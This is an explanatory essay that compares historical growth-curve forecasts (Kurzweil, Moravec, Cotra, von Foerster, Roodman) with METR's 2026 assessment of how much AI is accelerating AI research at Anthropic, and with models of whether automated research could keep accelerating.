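Two years of ECI scores are too few to show whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic, but much longer records exist. Kurzweil used a century of data on the price of calculation, and the roboticist Hans Moravec compared that trend with the power of the human brain. Others fitted curves to thousands of years of population and economic output. The predicted dates fall between the 2020s and mid-century, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the brain estimates and Kurzweil's forecasts depend on the same hardware trend.

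### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed this law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and extended it in a 2001 essay. He argues that technological progress speeds up because people use the products of each stage to build the next, as engineers use existing computers to design new chips. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but people then replace it, as they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, and the overall trend continues. He concluded that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

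The mathematics behind this is short. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W be knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get the double exponential growth he claims, he adds N, the amount spent on computation:

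dW/dt = bNV

The proportional growth rate of W is now abN, so if spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. All the acceleration in these equations therefore comes from rising budgets. If spending levels off, W grows exponentially again. The equations also assume that new knowledge gets no harder to find as it accumulates.

The data support the law only in part. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) cites Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's estimates of the world's total computing capacity. Capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that, so its doubling time fell from about 16 months to 13 and then 12. Kurzweil expected this pattern, but total capacity also rises when people buy more machines. The price of calculation is not inflated this way, and it has fallen more slowly since 2023 than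 it did between 1980 and 2006. Still, it has fallen for some eighty years, through several changes of technology, which is strong evidence of exponential growth but not of Kurzweil's double exponential.

### Milestones, S-curves and the complexity brake

Kurzweil also plotted a far longer history, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between milestones keep shrinking. Critics reply that people choose milestones with hindsight, remembering recent inventions one by one but lumping thousands of years of improvements to stone tools into a single event. A list drawn up in 1900 would probably have shown the gaps shrinking towards 1900. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which removes the quirks of any one compiler but not a bias they all share. His graph also has a built-in slope, because the gap between one milestone and the next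 can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, so recent milestones always have short gaps. For these reasons, the milestones add very little to the case for a singularity.

The physicist Theodore Modis raised a more serious objection, that growth which looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve:

x = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, m is the date at which x reaches half of it, and k is the early growth rate. The percentage by which x falls below the matching exponential always equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling, x is 5% below the exponential. If the data contain errors of 10%, nobody can tell the two curves apart until x reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, when only about three doublings are left.

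Kurzweil accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new curve starts as the old one flattens. This has happened in computing, but past curves don't guarantee another successor. Modis's formula can't date the end of the sequence, because nobody can measure L in advance. Modis also argued that innovation as a whole had stopped speeding up by the late 2010s. That looks premature for AI, given the speed-up in 2024.

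In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that research slows down as scientists learn more about something as intricate as the mind, because each further step requires more specialised knowledge. They called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and that software had improved as impressively as hardware.

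Chip-making shows both effects. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that each improvement in chips costs more than the last, but that the world's capacity to pay for such research is greater than ever. Rising costs alone therefore don't settle whether a singularity will occur. As Letters from Prometheus puts it, a singularity requires abilities to accumulate consistently faster than difficulties grow.

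### Kurzweil's dated forecasts

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. His 2005 curve projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2023. He expects AI to reach human level and pass a Turing test by 2029, which would have left six years for software to catch up. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Kurzweil agreed on precise rules for the test in 2002, for a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

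Kurzweil derives the date 2045 from the same curve. By then $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations per second, so a trillion dollars of yearly spending would add 10^35 each year. Ten billion human brains together perform 10^26, one billionth as much. Letters from Prometheus points out that Kurzweil never explains why a billionfold advantage should mark the singularity, rather than a millionfold or trillionfold one. He expects people to merge with AI by 2045 through brain implants with millions of channels.

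| Forecast | For the year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Most books, music, films and games sell without a physical object | 2009 | Too early; since true of music and games, but not of books |
| Disk drives are on their way out | 2009 | Too early; most new laptops have since dropped them |
| Life expectancy exceeds 100 | 2019 | Wrong; the world average was about 73 |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 operations per second | 2023 | About a hundred times too high |
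| AI passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| $1,000 buys 10^26 operations per second | 2045 | Far above the present trend |

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct. Letters from Prometheus reports two much harsher reviews, by volunteers from the discussion forum LessWrong, of forecasts he made in 1999. Of 172 claims about 2009, they judged 42% true, 46% false and the rest too vague to assess. Of 105 claims about 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. But many of the 2009 claims that they judged false in 2012 had come true by 2020. Kurzweil is better at predicting what will happen than when, which matters because his two best-known forecasts are dates.

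Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2045 looks unreachable. In his data, $1,000 bought about 10^14 operations per second in 2023. To reach his forecast of 10^26 by 2045, that figure would have to double every six and a half months. At the recent pace of a doubling every 21 months, it would reach about 6 × 10^17, and Letters from Prometheus gives 10^19 as the most that can be expected. Spending, however, has far exceeded what he expected, with investment in AI chips and data centres already close to a trillion dollars a year. If AI does reach human level by 2029, it will be because companies bought enormous amounts of computing even though it had not become as cheap as he expected.

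### Matching the brain

In 1998, Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run about 10^14 instructions per second to match the brain, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job of detecting edges and movement. Such a program needed about a billion instructions per second, and Moravec multiplied that by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

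He was right about the hardware, judging by Kurzweil's price data. But Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed is a hundred times higher than his, and at the recent pace of improvement that difference alone delays parity by almost 12 years. A machine as fast as the brain would also need software. Allen and Greaves thought that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, which they expected to come slowly.

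Ajeya Cotra dealt with part of this objection in her 2020 "biological anchors" report. She asked how much compute it would take to train a system rather than run one, so that learning could replace programming by hand. One of her anchors is a human lifetime. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it performs about 10^24 in the first thirty years of life. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41. Her estimates for training brain-sized neural networks with existing methods fell between these two.

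To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had to assume how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would be willing to spend. The date is the year in which the largest affordable training run first meets the requirement. She put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2100 at about 80%, defining it as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times its present rate.

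The predicted date depends more on the choice of anchor than on the growth trend. Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, so the date that anchor predicts has already passed. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger than the Grok 4 run. Developers will reach it in about 12 years if effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, or in about 30 years if growth slows to threefold a year.

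Allen and Greaves were too pessimistic about software, because deep learning has produced systems that write programs and prove theorems even though we have no complete theory of the mind. But they were right that matching the brain's hardware isn't enough to match human ability, since no laboratory has used a lifetime's worth of computing to train a system that can do everything an adult can.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

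In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They argued that crowding holds back most species because the animals compete, whereas people cooperate, so a larger population can solve more problems and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years:

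N = 179 billion / T^0.99

N is the population and T is the number of years left before a date in mid-November 2026. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes about half the time remaining. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The article added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

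The day has now passed. The table compares the formula with rounded historical figures, mostly from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The 2000 figure is a United Nations estimate, and the July 2026 figure is a US Census Bureau projection in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
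|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 billion | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

The formula predicted world population well for decades. It beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall that Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The population began to fall behind the formula only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

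Population growth had already peaked in the 1960s. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* dates the peak to 1963, at about 2.3% a year, while Roodman gives 2.1% in 1968. The formula requires growth of 0.99/T a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth therefore dropped below the required rate in the 1970s, but the population was several hundred million above the formula's curve and didn't fall below it until the 1990s. The failure was visible in growth rates well over a decade before it appeared in the totals. Similarly, a measure of AI progress can stay on or above a hyperbolic curve for years after its doubling time has stopped shrinking.

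Von Foerster and his colleagues misjudged why the population was growing. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that it grew because fewer people died young, thanks to sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survived, families had fewer of them. Wider access to contraception, women's education and the move to cities reduced births further. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. For the formula to hold, the population would have had to grow more than 5% a year from 2007 onward, roughly as fast as a country with the highest birth rates on record would grow if nobody died.

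The article was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and partly a warning, since it recommended halving the birth rate. The date's margin of 5.5 years either way allowed only for scatter in the data, not for the possibility that the curve would stop applying. *End of the world in 2026* finds that the same kind of curve also fits the data reasonably well with a doomsday around 2100. Growth also hadn't followed one curve throughout history. Birchenall calculates that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

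### Twelve thousand years of economic output

The predicted date was wrong, but the idea that more people produce faster progress survived, and *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave it a better foundation. One person's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster. If technology in turn limits how many people the land can feed, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

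Kremer tested this on societies that lost contact with one another when the seas rose after the last ice age. Those that started with more people went on to develop more advanced technology and denser populations, as the theory implies. This is better evidence than the curve because it compares separate societies. Kremer's world population series goes back a million years, but the earliest figures are very weak. Hanson (2000) notes that they come from a 1960 article that cites no sources and was not peer-reviewed.

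Economic output accelerated even more than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that production above subsistence rose both in total and per person, so until 1973 world output grew roughly in proportion to the square of population.

Roodman fitted a curve to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. By his figures, annual output rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion over that period, in 1990 prices. He added random shocks to the model, partly in the hope of making infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but the fitted model still makes it almost certain, with a one in 10^69 chance that it never happens. Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), Roodman still gives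 a median of 2047.

An example from Roodman shows where the acceleration comes from. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people invest enough to double everything. Doubling both the inputs and the technology quadruples output. The next generation can therefore add four units of each instead of one, raising each from two to six. This triples both the inputs and the technology, so output grows ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold. The standard growth models of the 1950s don't produce this acceleration because technology in them improves at a constant rate, however rich a society becomes.

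Roodman acknowledges that growth in the 19th century was much faster than his model would have predicted from earlier data, and that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier. The gap is widening, and his fitted curve implies that world output would grow by about 8.5% in 2026, while actual growth is nearer 3%. The odds of one in 10^69 hold only if the model is correct, so they have the same defect as von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy could use up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

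He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat such infinities as signs of an approaching change of regime. Population growth fits this interpretation, but the change was a slowdown, and nothing in the fitted curve indicated that it would be.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if new ideas get harder to find, even constant growth requires ever more people looking for them. On this account, hyperbolic growth stopped because wealth no longer produced more researchers. It could resume if companies could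 buy chips and run AI researchers on them, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

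## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

AI companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones, although people still direct the work. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from one company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them twelve times as productive. Both figures could be roughly right, because staff productivity and the pace of model progress are different quantities.

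### From faster work to faster progress

Speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. An AI assistant triples the speed of coding, so that part now takes one hour and 20 minutes. The day's work takes five hours and 20 minutes instead of eight hours, which makes the researcher 1.5 times as fast. Even if the assistant wrote the code instantly, the other four hours would remain and the gain would be only twofold. In general,

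S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the overall gain. The formula assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of tasks.

Faster researchers don't speed up a laboratory's research by the same factor, because experiments also need compute. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety:

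speed of research = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the same compute, research goes 1.25 times as fast. Models also improve because training runs get larger, and faster research doesn't change how quickly the runs grow. *Rosetta Stone* estimates that better methods and more training compute have contributed about equally to past gains. If methods improve 1.25 times as fast and training compute grows as before, models improve about 1.1 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for larger speedups.

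| Researchers' speed | Speed of research with the same compute | Pace of model progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.25× | 1.1× |
| 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| 5× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 2.5× |

The exponents and the equal split are rough estimates, and the calculation leaves out any tendency for new ideas to get harder to find. But it gives a sense of how much of a gain in researchers' productivity can fail to show up in benchmark scores.

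### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces a list of what METR saw. It includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code by team, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key members of staff. Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

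The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that over those two years Claude went from a chatbot that could not process images to a model that Anthropic said could work unaided on a piece of software for more than 30 hours.

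The data include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. With public models alone, Zvi concedes, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is much harder to defend with the three newer models included. They are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The public ECI, which kept a nearly constant pace in 2026, does not include them. It also follows the best model from any company, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier does.

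METR thinks a doubling is likely but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.3, Anthropic would have made about 16 months of progress in a year, which might easily pass unnoticed. At 3, it would have made three years of progress. The confidence interval reflects how widely the scores scatter around a trend, but not the possibility that they measure the wrong thing. The ratio is also accurate only if points on the index are equal in size.

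### How much of the increase came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic did use more compute, but steady growth in compute tends to produce a steady rise in the index. Compute could have made the index rise faster only if compute growth had also sped up, and METR found no such change.

Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, though Infobae notes that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its original level. With the same share, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times if the true speed-up was 1.3, and 2.6 times if it was 3. Uncertainty about the size of the speed-up therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about its cause.

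Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have made progress faster without AI's help. Rodriguez argues that any of these may have started the speed-up, but none can explain why it lasted. That argument is weaker for a breakthrough, because a new training method can raise the pace for a long time. Reasoning models raised it in 2024, and the faster pace lasted at least two years. METR may have good evidence against a second such breakthrough, but the public version omits most of its reasoning about the 80%.

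METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then. If so, either the other causes weakened and AI made up the difference, or the pace at the end of the period was higher than the average of 1.9. METR allows for the second possibility by citing signs that some growth rates had recently risen further as one reason its estimate may be too low.

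The finding surprised METR's researchers, who had thought a large speed-up unlikely because research gets harder and progress depends heavily on compute. Most of those who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, though they still disagree with each other. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. These expectations make it less likely that METR was biased towards finding a large speed-up. METR also accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

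### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to publish its broad conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Even the full report might not settle the question, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

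Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

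Other limits would remain even with full access. The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, mostly ones whose results are easy to verify. METR is less certain how far the speed-up extends to broader or vaguer work, which AI does less well. METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the error could be in either direction.

Second, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after OpenAI, so for much of the baseline period it was not yet selling the kind of model that had raised the pace elsewhere. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster, a measured speed-up of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.5 times.

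### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a practical reason to measure this speedup, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, defines a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. The two baselines are the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the acceleration must seem likely to increase if the trend continues. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is much easier to achieve.

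With the second baseline, a company could not cross the threshold merely by recovering from a slow starting period, because its best earlier year would count too.

On 10 November 2026, in a document for its forthcoming share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a forecast. But outsiders can't judge the forecast because, as Zinner points out, Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk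 Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that July's models had already crossed the threshold.

Companies have a reasonable case for acting on forecasts. A benchmark score becomes available only after the research behind the model is finished, so a company that waits for the trend to show a doubling will notice it late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the same document that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

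### Counting code

The most widely quoted figures on automated research are about code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. That share doesn't measure speed, because if engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they would have spent writing their own, Claude could write all of it without saving them any time.

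The quantity of code is more informative. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to work out what this implies for a researcher's total output. A simple economic model gives

U = M^β

where U is the gain in total output, M is the growth in the amount of code and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. By Greenblatt's rule, this would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

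Here researchers can change their mix of tasks, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking harder about which ones to run. If the mix were fixed, as in the example of the eight-hour day, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that the mix has changed a lot or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

The gain in total output barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time from coding to other tasks, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast per hour. Total output then rises by a factor of 2.75. If code is an excellent replacement, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so coding needs to be only about four times as fast per hour, and total output rises about threefold. The smaller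 speedup and the extra time spent coding nearly cancel because 8 is close to the square of e, the base of natural logarithms, which is about 7.4.

The calculation is much more sensitive to how much a line of code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers who used AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per completed task. If AI now inflates Anthropic's code by 1.8 times, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Under the same assumption, Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, gives only a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain. Researchers may also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for following long-running agents and completely reworking a project's statistics for a single check.

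Kwa's central estimate for coding tools alone is 2.5×, though some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that AI helps only with code, which is probably too pessimistic. A gain of only 1.3× on the non-coding half of the work would raise his 2.8× figure to 3.2×.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research itself, estimating in a September 2026 post that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Todd extrapolates the trend and projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. But the present figure implies a fairly modest gain in speed. If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of people's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the company would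 work 1.35 times as fast. Models probably take over the easiest work first, so extrapolating from 26% towards 100% assumes that they will take over the hardest research as quickly as the easiest.

### What people report about their own speed

Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in October 2026 that it made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. This was twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come partly from informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort.

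The estimates would be hard to believe even if everyone had thought carefully about them. By the formula for a fixed mix of tasks, a twelvefold gain requires AI to speed up at least 92% of a person's work. Everything it doesn't help with, including meetings, reading and deciding what to do next, would have to fit into 40 minutes of the old eight-hour day. Some staff may have been thinking only of the tasks they use AI for. Others may have counted work they would never have done without it.

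Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of this kind. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose the tools if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in one. The author doubts that Anthropic meant this, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The 349 respondents reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, according to METR's *Featured Research*. This is far below twelve times, but the respondents worked in many places and used the public models of early 2026. METR doubts that even these gains are as large as reported.

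METR had similar doubts about a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says 16 staff were surveyed. In its first review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people are bad at judging their own productivity gains.

In a trial with experienced open-source developers, METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, so it is not evidence that the tools of 2026 slow anyone down.

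The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. An error of that size would reduce a reported twelvefold gain to about eightfold or ninefold, so the trial alone can't refute the claim. According to the first table, AI's share of the speed-up that METR measured would correspond to researchers working about five times as fast. That is less than Anthropic's staff reported and more than Kwa inferred from their code.

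METR later repeated the trial with newer models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives signs that these models speed developers up, but random assignment had become an unreliable way to measure the effect. Some developers declined to take part because they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Developers who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to do either, so the results probably understate its effect.

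### What AI can do without people

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and that AI does little research from start to finish on its own. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon contribute more.

Outside tests still show a wide gap between writing working code and doing acceptable research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and newer models have come out since, but engineering was not what held the research back in these tests.

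Even in programming, passing a test is a lower standard than satisfying a colleague. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests (summarised in METR's *Notes*). In the 2025 trial, code that an agent wrote on its own often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how fast agents are improving.

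A model that needs correction can still save time if checking and repairing its work takes less time than doing it from scratch. Agents that often fail when unaided can therefore still greatly speed up the people who supervise them. Dario Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that AI systems could not yet develop the next generation by themselves but might soon be able to. He also announced that Anthropic would wait two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable.

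## Could AI research done by AI keep accelerating?

In 2026 AI systems sped up AI research, but people still directed it. If AI could do all of the work on a fixed stock of chips, each improvement in software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Whether progress accelerates or dies away depends on which effect is stronger.

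Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show how progress could either slow down or accelerate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the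 one before.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe this with an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of hardware can do, and let R be research effort. Then

dA/dt = k · R^a · A^(1−b)

where k is a constant. The exponent a allows for duplicated effort. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If a is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With b at 0, a constant research effort doubles A at regular intervals. With b at 1, the same effort adds a fixed amount to A each year, so every doubling takes twice as long as the last.

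In most industries b is clearly above zero. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

When people do the research, R does not depend on A. When AI does it on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

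dA/dt = k · A^(1+a−b)

which is hyperbolic growth if a is larger than b. The condition for acceleration is therefore

r = a/b > 1

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. If b is 1, it takes 87% as long when r is 1.2 and 115% as long when r is 0.8. The table gives the total time as a multiple of the time taken by the first doubling.

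| Growth in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| About a thousandfold | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| About a millionfold | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinite | 7.7 | never | never |

The three cases differ little over the first few doublings. If the first doubling took three months, a 32-fold gain would take about a year with r at 1.2 and 20 months with r at 0.8. Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Efficiency grows about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which is roughly how much the capacity of leading AI systems now grows over the same period from software and hardware together. The example assumes no duplicated effort, so a is 1, b is 1.43 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed of growth also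 depends on the separate values of a and b.

### Estimates of r

No company has handed all its research to AI, so estimates of r come from research by people. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

with both rates expressed as the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Tadepalli collects estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). The table adds his own estimate and Forethought's.

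| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software generally | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

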